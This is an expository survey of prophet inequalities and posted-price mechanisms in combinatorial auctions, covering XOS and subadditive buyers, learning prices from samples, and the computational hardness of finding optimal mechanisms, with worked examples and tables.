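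A prophet inequality guarantees a seller some fraction of the average welfare that a prophet, who knows every buyer's value in advance, achieves. Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved in the 1970s that a seller with one item can always secure half of that average, and Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a single fixed price is enough.

Saha and Parashar (2023), in *Prophet inequalities for subadditive combinatorial auctions*, give a short proof that prices the item at p, half the average highest value. Let q be the probability that the item sells, so that average revenue is pq. Each buyer has at least a 1 − q chance of finding the item unsold, whatever their own value. The buyers' combined average gain is therefore at least 1 − q times the average excess of the highest value over p, and that excess is at least 2p − p = p. Welfare is revenue plus the buyers' gains, so on average it is at least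 pq + p(1 − q) = p, half of what the prophet gets.

### Pricing each item at half its contribution

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier extended this argument to many items and XOS buyers in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*. For each possible combination of valuations, the seller finds the best allocation. Each buyer's XOS valuation is built from additive price lists, and the seller picks the list that gives the value of the buyer's package in that allocation. An item's contribution is its entry on its owner's list, and the contributions add up to the optimal welfare. The seller then prices each item at half its average contribution.

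Suppose buyer 1 needs only one item and values either a or b at 4. Buyer 2 wants only a, and values it at 10 or at nothing with equal probability. The best allocation gives b to buyer 1, and a to buyer 2 when they want it. In that allocation, a contributes 5 on average and b contributes 4. Each price is half the item's average contribution, so a is priced at 2.5 and b at 2. Buyer 1 takes b because it is cheaper, which leaves a for buyer 2 and achieves the best allocation. Without prices, buyer 1 might have taken a.

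In general, let pⱼ be the price of item j and qⱼ the probability that it sells. Revenue from the item averages pⱼqⱼ. The buyers' gains are harder to bound, because the package a buyer should get depends on other people's valuations, and so does the set of items that are still available. The proof separates the two by resampling:

1. When buyer i arrives, imagine a fresh random draw of everyone else's valuation.
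2. Find the package that i would get in the best allocation for i's true valuation and these imaginary ones.
3. Let i buy the items in that package that are still available and contribute more than they cost.

The imaginary purchase is only a step in the proof. Buyer i actually picks their favourite package, so they gain at least as much as they would from the imaginary one. The imaginary package doesn't depend on what earlier buyers took, and buyer i's true valuation combined with the fresh draws has the same distribution as the real valuations. Summed over all buyers, item j therefore contributes 2pⱼ to the imaginary packages on average and costs at most pⱼ on average. It is available with probability at least 1 − qⱼ, so it adds at least pⱼ(1 − qⱼ) to the buyers' gains. Adding the expected revenue pⱼqⱼ gives at least pⱼ for each item. The prices add up to half the optimum, so expected welfare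 is at least half the optimum.

The ratio is therefore 2, the best possible even for one item. It holds for every order of arrival, even if an adversary picks each buyer after seeing the earlier sales. An error of at most δ in the price of each of m items reduces welfare by at most mδ. A seller who cannot compute the best allocation can set prices using any approximation algorithm and secure at least half of that algorithm's welfare. For XOS buyers, the polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of 1.58 therefore gives prices with a ratio of about 3.16.

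The guarantee of 2 doesn't contradict Qiu's theorem that deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms for XOS bidders have a ratio that grows as a power of m. Qiu's bound concerns the worst combination of valuations, while the guarantee holds on average over a distribution that the seller knew when setting the prices.

### Subadditive buyers

Only XOS buyers always have an additive list that adds up to the full value of their package without overstating the value of any part. The subadditive buyer in the earlier example values single items at 2, pairs at 3 and all three at 5. The best list that doesn't overstate any part gives each item 1.5, which adds up to only 4.5. With m items, the total can fall short by a factor of order log m, so the same pricing method only gives a ratio of order log m.

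Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier improved this to order log log m in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (2020), using one fixed price per item that is the same for every buyer. Suppose a buyer with valuation v should get the package U, and earlier buyers may already have taken some part T of it. They proved that there are item prices and a random target package S inside U such that, for every possible T,

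p(T) + E[v(S without T) − p(S)] ≥ v(U)/α,

where p(T) is the total price of the items in T, E is the average over S, and α is of order log log m. The first term is the revenue from the items the buyer lost. The second is a lower bound on what the buyer gains by going for S. Aiming at only part of U helps because a small part can hold much of the value. If k items are worth √k, for instance, a quarter of them are worth half as much as the whole. The seller can then charge more per item and rely on selling fewer of them.

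*A Constant Factor Prophet Inequality for Online Combinatorial Auctions* (Correa and Cristi, 2023) proved that a ratio of 6 is possible for any number of items. The seller draws an imaginary valuation for every buyer, turns each valuation into random scores for the items, and sets each item's threshold to its highest imaginary score. When a real buyer arrives, the seller generates scores from their valuation in the same way and gives them every remaining item for which their score beats the threshold.

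The factor of 6 is a loss of 2 multiplied by a loss of 3. Real and imaginary scores have the same distribution, so the set of items where the best imaginary score beats every real one has the same distribution as the set where the best real score beats every imaginary one. Together the two sets contain every item. Items in the first set never sell, so they are available to everyone, and by subadditivity a buyer can expect at least half the value of the items they would win. The factor of 3 comes from comparing the buyer's scores with two independent sets of thresholds. If the scores are well chosen, the buyer's scores and the two sets of thresholds play symmetric roles, and the buyer wins at least a third of the value of their package.

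The thresholds resemble prices, but the buyers don't choose anything and the seller has to see their valuations. Correa and Cristi write that their algorithm "cannot be implemented with posted prices". They get a truthful mechanism with the same ratio in another way. Let V(R) be the average welfare that the best online rule gets from the later buyers if the items in R remain. The seller offers the current buyer each package X at the price V(R) − V(R without X), which is the average welfare that later buyers lose if X is sold. At these prices, the buyer's favourite package is the one the best online rule would have given them, and that rule gets at least as much welfare on average as the one with scores.

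*Power of Posted-price Mechanisms for Prophet Inequalities* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a rule that allocates items to buyers one at a time can always be converted to posted prices without lowering expected welfare. Suppose a rule sells an item to a buyer half the time, whatever their value. A price at the buyer's median value sells it equally often, but only when the value is high. For packages, the seller calculates how likely the original rule is to give the buyer each package, given what earlier buyers received. The seller then matches packages to the buyer's possible valuations so that expected value is as high as possible while each package keeps the same probability. Linear programming duality shows that some list of package prices makes the buyer choose exactly this way. The buyer's expected value is at least as high as under the original rule, and the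 items left for later buyers follow the same probabilities, so expected welfare can't fall.

Both conversions use prices for whole packages that differ between buyers and depend on earlier sales. With 30 items, each buyer's price list could have a billion entries, while the 2020 mechanism needs only 30 prices, one per item. Whether such item prices can achieve a constant ratio for subadditive buyers is still open, according to MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*.

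Correa and Cristi used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable scores exist, but the proof gives no practical way to find them. MacRury and colleagues instead build the scores recursively in expected polynomial time, with a ratio of 6 + ε. Cristi and Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions*, report that Kroll and colleagues have since reached 4 + ε.

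Cristi and Zhang also proved that no online rule can achieve a ratio of 2 for subadditive buyers. Their hard case has m = 2,593 items and four buyers. The first three buyers can get the full value of 1 from every item, but only if they all divide the items in the same way, and the division that suits all three becomes clear only when the third arrives. The fourth buyer usually wants nothing, but occasionally values the items so highly that their total value to that buyer averages m − 1. The prophet therefore averages close to 2m − 1.

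A seller who decides as buyers arrive can't earn more than m. With probability at least 7/12, the first three buyers end up with different divisions, which lowers the total by a further 1, either immediately or through what the fourth buyer would pay for the leftovers. The seller therefore averages at most m − 7/12, slightly less than half of 2m − 1. A larger construction with a growing number of buyers raises the lower bound on the ratio to about 2.25, so the best ratio for subadditive buyers lies between about 2.25 and 4. With at most three buyers, it is 2.

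### Buyers who want whole packages

Item prices do worse when items are complements. In *Optimal Item Pricing in Online Combinatorial Auctions*, Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2022) found that the best possible ratio with item prices is d + 1 when no buyer has a use for more than d items and valuations are otherwise unrestricted.

Their example has d items and two buyers. The first buyer wants only one item and values any of them at 1. The second wants all d items and values the set at 1/ε with a small probability ε and at slightly less than d otherwise. If any item costs less than 1, the first buyer takes it and welfare is 1. If every item costs at least 1, the set costs at least d, so the second buyer buys it only in the rare case, and average welfare is again 1. Always giving the set to the second buyer yields average welfare of nearly d + 1.

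To show that d + 1 is always achievable, take any prices and look at the package A that buyer i receives in the prophet's allocation. Its surplus is i's average value for A minus its average cost, counting only the cases in which i gets exactly A, and it is zero if this difference is negative. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which each item costs exactly the sum of the surpluses of all the packages that contain it. Let Z be the sum of all the surpluses. At the end of the sale, every package falls into one of two groups:

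- Some item in the package sold, and the revenue from that item covers the package's surplus.
- Nothing in the package sold, so its buyer could have bought it and gained the surplus.

Welfare is therefore at least Z. The optimum is at most Z plus the sum of all the prices. Each package counts towards the price of at most d items, so the prices add up to at most dZ, and the optimum is at most (d + 1)Z.

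Uncertainty about valuations explains only part of this loss. Correa and colleagues showed that even if the seller knows every valuation and each buyer wants one particular package, item prices can't guarantee a ratio better than order √d. The rest of the loss comes from pricing each package at the sum of its items' prices. In the example, a seller who charged a flat 1.5 for any package would sell nothing to the first buyer and everything to the second, which is optimal. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier had earlier shown that package prices achieve a ratio of 2 for any valuations, provided the seller knows them all.

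### Learning prices from samples

Sellers don't usually know the distributions of buyers' values, but they may have records of past sales. Half of an item's average contribution to welfare is hard to estimate from a few records because rare events can dominate the average. Suppose the first buyer values an item at 1, and the second values it at 10,000 with a probability of 1% and at 0 otherwise. The right price is about 50, which keeps the item for the second buyer and yields an average welfare of 100. But a seller with 20 samples has an 82% chance of never seeing the high value, and would then price the item at 0.5 and sell it to the first buyer for a welfare of 1.

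The median is more reliable. If an item sells with probability one half at price p, average revenue is p/2, and the buyers gain at least half of the item's average contribution, less p/2. Adding the two cancels the price, so welfare is at least half the contribution. In the example, the seller could toss a coin between a price just below 1 and one just above it. The first buyer buys in half the cases, the second gets a chance to buy in the other half, and average welfare is 50.5 against an optimum of 101. Twenty samples are more than enough to find this price.

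Dütting, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) extended median prices to many items and XOS buyers in *Online Combinatorial Allocations and Auctions with Few Samples*. They proved that there are prices at which every item sells with probability one half, and that a seller can learn them well enough for a ratio of 2 + ε. Such prices are hard to find because changing one item's price affects the sales of all the others. The learning method needs a number of samples polynomial in m, and the paper leaves open whether it could run in polynomial time.

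In October 2026, Rubinstein and Singla reached the same ratio in polynomial time with only order log log m samples. They treat the search for prices as a game with one imaginary player per item, who raises the price if the item sells more than half the time and lowers it if the item sells less. Median prices are a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning fixed choices from which no player gains by deviating. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, but players can reach a correlated equilibrium, at least approximately, by playing repeatedly and shifting toward choices that would have done better in earlier rounds. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends a choice to each player, and no player gains by deviating from the recommendation.

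The seller can therefore use a random list of prices instead of a single list of median prices, as long as each item sells about half the time at the prices drawn for it. The proof requires even less than this, because some deviations from one half do no harm. Suppose an item contributes 10 to the optimum on average, so the proof needs 5 from it. The table shows the revenue plus the buyers' gains that the proof guarantees.

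| Price | Sells 80% of the time | Sells 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 | 0.4 + 6.4 = 6.8 |
| 8 | 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 |

The harm comes from low prices that sell too often and high prices that sell too rarely. The seller only has to prevent this pattern, in three steps:

1. A few samples give a plausible price range, which the seller divides into N levels, where N is of order log m.
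2. For each further sample, the seller simulates the sale for each item with the other prices held fixed. An item sells at every price below some critical level and at none above it, so one sample shows how the item would have done at every price. The seller then adjusts the probabilities of that item's price levels.
3. At the end, the seller picks one of these rounds at random, draws each item's price from that round's probabilities, adds a small random markup and posts the prices.

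The adjustment only has to rule out N − 1 possible improvements, each of which raises every price up to some cutoff and lowers every price above it. Learning to do as well as K alternatives takes order log K rounds, so order log N samples are enough, which is order log log m. The prices are fixed before any real buyer arrives, so the mechanism is universally truthful, but the seller has to know the order in which buyers will arrive.

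The table shows how the guarantee depends on the seller's information. In the last two entries, the seller sees each buyer's valuation on arrival, so the mechanisms are not truthful.

| Seller's information | Buyers | Ratio | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distributions | XOS | 2 | Yes |
| Order log log m samples | XOS | 2 + ε | Yes |
| One sample per buyer | XOS | order log log m | Yes |
| One sample per buyer | XOS | 10.4 | No |
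| One sample per buyer | Subadditive | 120 | No |

Chawla and Dang (2026) prove the factor of 120 in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, and they obtained the factor of 10.4 in earlier work. Their subadditive rule uses scores and thresholds, as Correa and Cristi's does, but computes the scores from only the buyer's valuation and a tentative package. Banihashem and colleagues' conversion to package prices would not make these rules truthful, because it requires either the distributions or many samples.

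### No distributions at all

If the seller knows nothing about the valuations in advance, it has to learn about them from the buyers. The guarantee must then hold for every combination of valuations, averaged only over the mechanism's random draws. Guarantees for XOS buyers have improved over two decades. The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for a million items, using base-2 logarithms and omitting the constants, which differ between results.

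| Year | Ratio, up to constants | At a million items |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | √m | 1,000 |
| 2006 | (log m)² | 397 |
| 2007 | log m · log log m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √(log m) | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 80 |
| 2021 | (log log m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | log log m | 4.3 |

The 2005 mechanism is deterministic and the others are randomised. The formulas describe growth as m increases and are a poor guide to any particular auction, as the apparent step backwards in 2019 shows. With the constants ignored, (log log m)³ is smaller than √(log m) only when m has more than 180 million digits.

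Rubinstein and Singla's 2026 mechanism handles the buyers in random order and chooses at random between two methods. One offers all the items as a single lot, using the first buyers only to set its price. This covers cases where a few very high values make up most of the optimum. The other method posts item prices:

1. The first half of the buyers get nothing. The highest value that any of them reports for the full set of items sets the scale.
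2. The seller builds a grid of order log m price levels around this scale.
3. The seller divides the remaining buyers into blocks, whose number is of order log log m. The earliest blocks serve for training, the last is for real sales, and the seller ignores those in between. Before each training block the seller draws a list of prices, then simulates sales to part of the block and adjusts the probabilities as in the version with samples.
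4. The seller picks one of the stored price lists at random and posts it to the last block. Only these buyers can buy anything.

The ratio comes from the last step, because training takes on the order of log log m blocks and a single block can be expected to hold only its share of the optimal welfare. The mechanism therefore secures about a 1/log log m fraction of the optimal welfare. As in the sampling mechanisms described above, buyers in the earlier blocks have no reason to lie.

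No known lower bound rules out a constant ratio. The communication bound for many XOS bidders is 1.58, even if they are honest. The much stronger bounds that grow with m apply to deterministic mechanisms, or to models in which buyers can't choose their favourite package from a price list. MacRury and colleagues note that the best known ratio for subadditive buyers is still of order (log log m)³.

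### When choosing a package is hard

All these guarantees assume that buyers pick their best package at the posted prices. Buyers with gross substitutes valuations can find that package with a polynomial number of value queries. For other buyers, finding it can be NP-hard, even if their valuation is simple to write down.

Suppose a buyer values a package at the sum of its item values, up to a cap of 20, and each item is priced at half its value. A package whose items add up to 20 or less gives a gain of half that sum. Beyond 20, extra items add to the cost but not to the value, so the buyer gains the maximum of 10 only from a package that adds up to exactly 20. Finding the best package therefore reveals whether any of the items add up to the cap, which is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem. With items worth 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14, the best package is 3 + 8 + 9. The number of packages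 doubles with each added item, reaching about 10¹⁵ at 50 items, and no known algorithm is fast on every long list of many-digit values.

Posted prices therefore shift a computation from the seller to the buyers. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier consider this reasonable, since no mechanism could be expected to satisfy buyers who cannot work out what they want. But a buyer who settles for a poor package may gain less than the proofs assume, and may take items that others needed. If the seller did the computation instead, the mechanism would be subject to the bound for truthful polynomial-time mechanisms, which is a ratio of about √m for submodular buyers.

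*Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Linda Cai, Clay Thomas and Matthew Weinberg, 2020) proposes a solution in which the seller gives each buyer advice, in the form of a fast procedure that takes the package the buyer has in mind and returns either the same package or a better one. A buyer follows the advice if they never choose a package that it would have improved. This is weaker than truthfulness, because the buyer may not end up with their best package, but it assumes only that buyers accept an improvement when shown one.

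For submodular buyers, good advice is easy to compute. The procedure goes through the available items once and builds a package S, adding an item whenever it increases the package's value by at least twice the item's price. It recommends S if S gives the buyer a larger gain than the package they had in mind. In the example, the procedure adds the items worth 3, 5 and 8 and rejects the other two, for a gain of 8 out of a possible 10.

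A buyer who follows the advice and buys S gains at least half of v(T) − 2p(T), the gain from T if all prices were doubled, for every other available package T. Every item in S added at least twice its price, so S costs at most half its value and the gain is at least v(S)/2. Every item outside S would add less than twice its price, so by submodularity v(T) is at most v(S) + 2p(T). Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

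The welfare proofs still work with such a loss. In the proof for known distributions, suppose the seller prices each item at a quarter of its average contribution instead of half. At doubled prices, the buyers can gain at least 4p − 2p = 2p from an unsold item. Half of that is p, which again equals the revenue from a sold item. The prices now add up to a quarter of the optimum, so the ratio is 4 instead of 2, and no submodular buyer has to solve an NP-hard problem. For the setting without distributions, Cai, Thomas and Weinberg proved that a slightly modified version of the 2019 mechanism keeps its ratio of order (log log m)³ for submodular buyers who follow the advice.

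## Complexity proofs: how hard it is to find the best mechanism

Running a posted-price sale takes almost no computation, but the seller has to choose the prices first. Some formulas give good prices, such as half of each item's average contribution to welfare. Finding the best prices, or the best mechanism of any kind, means searching a vast space of possible rules. That search can be intractable even when the best mechanism is a single price for all the items together.

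### Designing from a table of types

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm 2014, first presented in 2002) treats mechanism design as a computational problem. Each participant has a finite list of possible types, and the designer knows how likely each type is and how much a participant of that type values each outcome. A deterministic mechanism is a table that picks one outcome for every combination of reported types. No money changes hands, and the designer wants the strategy-proof table with the highest average welfare.

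Finding this table is NP-complete even with two participants, meaning it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The proof starts from a standard NP-hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network with no two linked. In the smallest case, the network has two linked points, A and B, and Alice and Bob each have type A or B with equal probability.

- If both report the same type, the designer can choose a high outcome, worth 2 to each of them, or a low outcome, worth 1 to each.
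- If they report different types, one of them gets 20 and the other gets 1, and the designer chooses who gets which.
- Lying costs the liar 20, unless it leads to a high outcome, which everyone values at 2.

Suppose the designer picks the high outcome when both report A and also when both report B. If Alice has type A and Bob has type B, one of them, say Bob, gets only 1, but he can get 2 by reporting A instead. A strategy-proof table can therefore use the high outcome for only one of the two types, and the best average welfare is (4 + 2 + 21 + 21)/4 = 12. In a larger network, no two linked types can both have the high outcome, so the best table shows the largest group of types with no links between them.

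The problem becomes easy if the designer may toss coins. When the reports differ, a fair coin can decide who gets 20. Each participant then expects 10.5, so lying to get 2 no longer pays. Both types can have the high outcome, and average welfare rises to 12.5. In general, let x(θ, o) be the probability that the mechanism picks outcome o when the reported types are θ. The designer maximises

Σ_θ P(θ) Σᵢ Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θ, o),

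where P(θ) is the probability of those types and uᵢ is participant i's utility. For every true type θᵢ, every lie θᵢ′ and all reports θ₋ᵢ of the others, honesty requires

Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, o) ≥ Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ, o).

The objective and constraints are all linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the table.

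The resulting mechanism is truthful only in expectation. If the coin in the example goes against Bob, he gets 1 and would have done better by lying. A universally truthful mechanism can't reach 12.5, because it is a random draw among strategy-proof tables, none of which achieves more than 12.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, points out that VCG already maximises welfare when the designer may collect payments and doesn't count them as a loss. If the payments must add up to zero, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best deterministic strategy-proof mechanism, even for two participants whose types are all equally likely. Conitzer remarks that many real applications would not accept a randomised mechanism. He wrote the note in 2015 and published it in October 2026.

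VCG does not generally maximize a seller's revenue, and a table listing the outcome for every buyer type can be too large to write out. A buyer who values each of 30 items at one of two amounts has about a billion types, although 90 numbers describe the distributions. Most of the results below concern whether a seller can find the revenue-maximizing mechanism in time polynomial in the length of such a description.

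### Pricing for a buyer who wants one item

Suppose a unit-demand buyer values each of two items, A and B, independently at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller posts a price for each item.

| Price of A | Price of B | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

At prices of 2 and 2, the buyer pays 2 unless both items are worth 1 to them. Cutting the price of B to 1 ensures a sale, but a buyer who values B at 2 will then take it for a gain of 1, even if they would have paid 2 for A. The seller therefore can't set the prices one at a time.

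The best price may not be one of the buyer's possible values. Suppose a buyer wants only one item. A is worth 4 or 5 to the buyer and B is worth 0 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. If A costs 4 and B costs 10, a buyer with values of 5 and 10 takes A. Lowering B's price to 9 makes B just as attractive to this buyer, and a tiny further discount makes the buyer choose B. Average revenue is then just under 6.5, compared with 5.5 at prices of 4 and 10, and 6.25 at prices of 5 and 10.

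Identical items may need different prices too. In an example from *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Teng and Wang, 2025), each of n items is worth 1 with probability 1/(2n), 0.5 with probability 1/n, and nothing otherwise. When n is large, the seller does best by pricing about 39% of the items at 0.5 and the rest at 1. This earns about 0.403 on average, against 0.393 if every item costs 1 and 0.388 if every item costs 0.5.

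Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Multidimensional Pricing*, determined how hard the general problem is when item values are independent. If each of the n items has at most two possible values, the best prices are easy to find because the seller only has to compare on the order of n² price lists. The problem is NP-complete if items can have three possible values, or if all items have the same distribution and the list of possible values can be long.

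Because prices need not be possible values, it wasn't obvious that the best prices could be written down briefly. Chen and colleagues divided the space of price lists into cells and showed that a shortest-path calculation finds the best prices within any one cell. It follows that if all the values are whole numbers, some best price list consists of whole numbers. But there are exponentially many cells, too many to check one by one.

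### Prices that are nearly the best

A problem may have a polynomial-time approximation scheme even if finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. For any fixed error ε, such a scheme finds a solution within a factor of 1 − ε of the best in polynomial time, although the exponent in the running time may grow quickly as ε shrinks.

*Extreme-Value Theorems for Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2018) gives an algorithm for independent values between 0 and 1 that finds prices whose revenue is at most ε below the best. The algorithm goes through the items one by one, groups price lists that lead to nearly the same distribution of revenue, and keeps only one list from each group. Its running time is polynomial in n raised to the power log³(1/ε)/ε⁴. For an error of 0.1, that power is about 370,000 (with logarithms to base 2). Cai and Daskalakis present the result as proof that polynomial-time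 algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best revenue, not as a practical method.

They also found that when each item's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the number of different prices needed for a 1 − ε share of the best revenue depends only on ε, not on the number of items. A monotone hazard rate means that, among buyers who would pay the current price, the share put off by a small increase never falls as the price rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all have this property. If the items are also identical and numerous, a single price is enough.

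An absolute error of ε is a weak guarantee when the best revenue is small. If the only valuable item is worth 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, the best revenue is 0.01, and an error of 0.01 could mean earning nothing. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives a scheme that instead guarantees a 1 − ε share of the best revenue for any independent discrete values.

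The obstacle had been near-ties, where two items offer a buyer almost the same gain. An algorithm needs to round values and prices to save time, but in a near-tie, rounding can move the buyer from an expensive item to a cheap one. Bowers and colleagues proved that at the best prices, most revenue comes from cases where the buyer also gains a lot. For example, the 10% of cases in which the buyer gains least produce at most 20% of the revenue. Two items rarely both offer an unusually large gain, so near-ties happen mostly in cases that bring in little revenue. The researchers' algorithm can therefore sort the buyer's possible gains into a fixed number of groups and ignore ties.

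All these schemes need independent item values. *Pricing Ordered Items* (Chawla, Teng and colleagues, 2021) reports that for correlated values, it is NP-hard to find prices that come within a factor of about √n of the best price list, where n is the number of items. With 100 items, that factor is about 10. The paper also reports that the problem becomes easier if the items fall into a few categories in which everyone agrees on the ranking. For example, a car dealer may sell several models, each in a basic, a standard and a luxury version. Buyers can disagree about how much better the luxury version is, as long as nobody prefers the standard one.

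For a fixed number of categories, Chawla and colleagues gave an approximation scheme that works even when values are correlated. It treats the luxury car as the basic car plus two upgrades, groups the upgrades by the scale of their prices, and sets the prices for each scale separately. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with one category. One exception is pricing delivery times for a parcel service whose customers each have a deadline and one fixed value for meeting it, where the best prices can be computed in polynomial time.

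### Learning prices from buyers' answers

A seller who doesn't know the distributions must learn them before computing any prices. Teng and Wang studied how many samples this takes for a unit-demand buyer whose values for n items are independent and lie between 0 and 1. If each sample contains one value for every item, n/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to come within ε of the best revenue.

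Shops can usually see whether somebody buys, but rarely how much they value an item. In Teng and Wang's second model, the seller picks one item and one price, and learns only whether a new buyer values the item at that price or more. About n²/ε³ such queries are enough for n items and an error of ε. With 10 items and an error of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 800,000 queries, compared with 4,000 full samples. Teng and Wang conjecture that no method needs substantially fewer queries. They proved this for a simplified version of the problem, in which the only constraint on prices is that the expected number of acceptable items is at most one.

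Revenue can fall when buyers value the items more, which complicates the analysis. Suppose item A is always worth 5, and item B is worth 10 or nothing with equal probability. Prices of 5 and 10 earn 7.5 on average. If A is instead worth 6 in a tenth of cases, a buyer who values it at 6 always takes it at these prices, and revenue falls to 7.25, which is the most the seller can then earn. Teng and Wang showed that small errors in the estimated distributions can cause only small losses of this kind, which is why learning from so few samples works.

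### Bundles and lotteries

A seller may earn more by selling items together when the buyer is additive, meaning that they value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Suppose two items are each independently worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Sold separately, each item earns 1 on average whether its price is 1 or 2, for a total of 2. A bundle priced at 3 sells unless both items are worth 1, so its average revenue is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

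Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, give a formula that shows that no other mechanism earns more in this example. Suppose each of m items is worth a or b independently, with a < b, and consider a buyer who values r items at b and the other c at a. Selling this buyer the c cheaper items as well brings in a for each of them. But it also forces the seller to lower the price for buyers with more high values, who could otherwise pretend to have fewer. The net gain per item is

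a − (b − a) · Pr[R > r] / (c · Pr[R = r]),

where R is the random number of high values. In the example, a buyer with no high values has r = 0 and c = 2, so the net gain is 1 − 0.75/(2 × 0.25) = −0.5. For a buyer with one high value, it is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The seller should therefore sell both items to anyone with at least one high value and nothing to anyone else, and a bundle price of 3 does exactly that.

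The solution extends to any number of bidders. The auction ranks them by how many items each alone reports as high. An item that somebody reports as high goes to the highest-ranked bidder who does so. The remaining items go together to the top-ranked bidder, or stay unsold if the net gain is negative. This auction is deterministic, and no randomised strategy-proof auction earns more.

In other settings, randomisation does raise revenue. Suppose a hotel guest wants one room and is equally likely to be one of three types. The first values a sea view at 10 and a garden view at nothing, the second has the opposite tastes, and the third values either room at 6. The best fixed prices are 6 for one room and 10 for the other, which earn 7.33 on average. The hotel earns more by charging 10 for either room and 6 for a room chosen by coin toss. The random room is worth only 5 to the first two types,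 so they pay 10, the third type pays 6, and average revenue is 8.67.

A menu may contain many such lotteries at different prices. Liu and colleagues recount that Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos found independent distributions for which no finite menu is optimal. The three also proved that finding the optimal mechanism for one additive buyer is #P-hard even if each item has only two possible values, as long as the items have different distributions. Chawla and colleagues cite a similar result for lotteries sold to a unit-demand buyer. An efficient algorithm for finding the exact optimum would collapse the standard hierarchy of complexity classes, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

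Even pricing a single bundle can be hard. *Optimal Pricing is Hard* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2015) considers the sale of one product, such as a car, whose value to the buyer is the sum of independent values for colour, size and other attributes. The car sells at a given price if these values add up to at least that price. With many attributes, calculating how often that happens involves counting the solutions of a subset-sum problem, which is #P-hard.

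Their proof turns this counting problem into a choice between two prices. One attribute is worth T + 1 with probability p and 1 otherwise, where T is a whole number. Each of the others is very unlikely to be worth anything. At a price of 1, the car always sells. At T + 1, revenue is

(T + 1)(p + (1 − p) · Pr[the other attributes are worth at least T]).

The best price is always one of these two. Raising p favours the higher price, so anyone who could always find the best price could also find the value of p at which the two tie. That value determines the unknown probability, which in turn determines the count.

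Liu and colleagues used a similar tie to show that the problem is hard even when the items are symmetric. Suppose two items are each worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. A bundle price of 3 always sells and earns 3, while a price of 4 sells three times in four and also earns 3 on average. They then added very rare values in between, so that the better price depends on how many combinations of these values reach 4, which is #P-hard to count when there are many items. They also had to prove that no lottery or other mechanism can use the rare values to earn more than both prices.

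The table shows the resulting picture for additive bidders whose item values all come from the same distribution.

| Possible values per item | Setting | Finding the optimal strategy-proof auction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Any number of bidders and items | Explicit formula |
| Any fixed number | Either the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed | Polynomial time |
| Unlimited | One bidder, many items | #P-hard |
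| Unlimited | Two items, many bidders | #P-hard |

In the last case, strategy-proofness itself adds to the computation. The maximum revenue for two items can be computed in polynomial time if honesty only has to be best on average, assuming that rivals are honest and their values follow the known distribution. The seller can then work with each bidder's average chances of winning. Strategy-proofness has to hold separately for every combination of rival reports, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

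Simple mechanisms can approximate the optimal revenue when item values are independent. For a unit-demand buyer, *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, a 2026 paper, reviews work on an easily computed price list that earns at least a quarter of the revenue from the best menu of lotteries. Teng and Wang cite a newer result that item prices can always earn at least a third of that revenue. The only known approximation scheme for the best lottery menu takes more than polynomial time.

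### Buyers who arrive in turn

When buyers arrive one after another, the welfare guarantees for posted prices compare the seller with a prophet who knows every value in advance. A fairer target is the online optimum, the highest average welfare that a seller with unlimited computing time but no foresight could achieve.

For one item and a known order of arrival, the online optimum is easy to compute by working backwards from the last buyer. If the last buyer values the item at 10 or 0 with equal probability, keeping it for them is worth 5 on average, so the second-to-last buyer should get it only if they value it at more than 5. With several items, the seller needs the expected value of keeping each set of items that might remain, and 30 items have about a billion subsets. Correa and Cristi made the best online rule truthful with package prices that are differences between these expected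 values, so a seller who wants to use those prices has to compute the values.

Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues (2021), in *Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching*, studied the case where every buyer wants one item, which they describe as matching taxis to passengers who each turn up with a known probability. They proved that approximating the online optimum within some constant factor below 1 is PSPACE-hard. In the proof, the seller and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the seller tries to make as many clauses true as possible. Early arrivals force the seller to make choices that represent settings of the variables, and later arrivals add more value when those choices satisfy the clauses.

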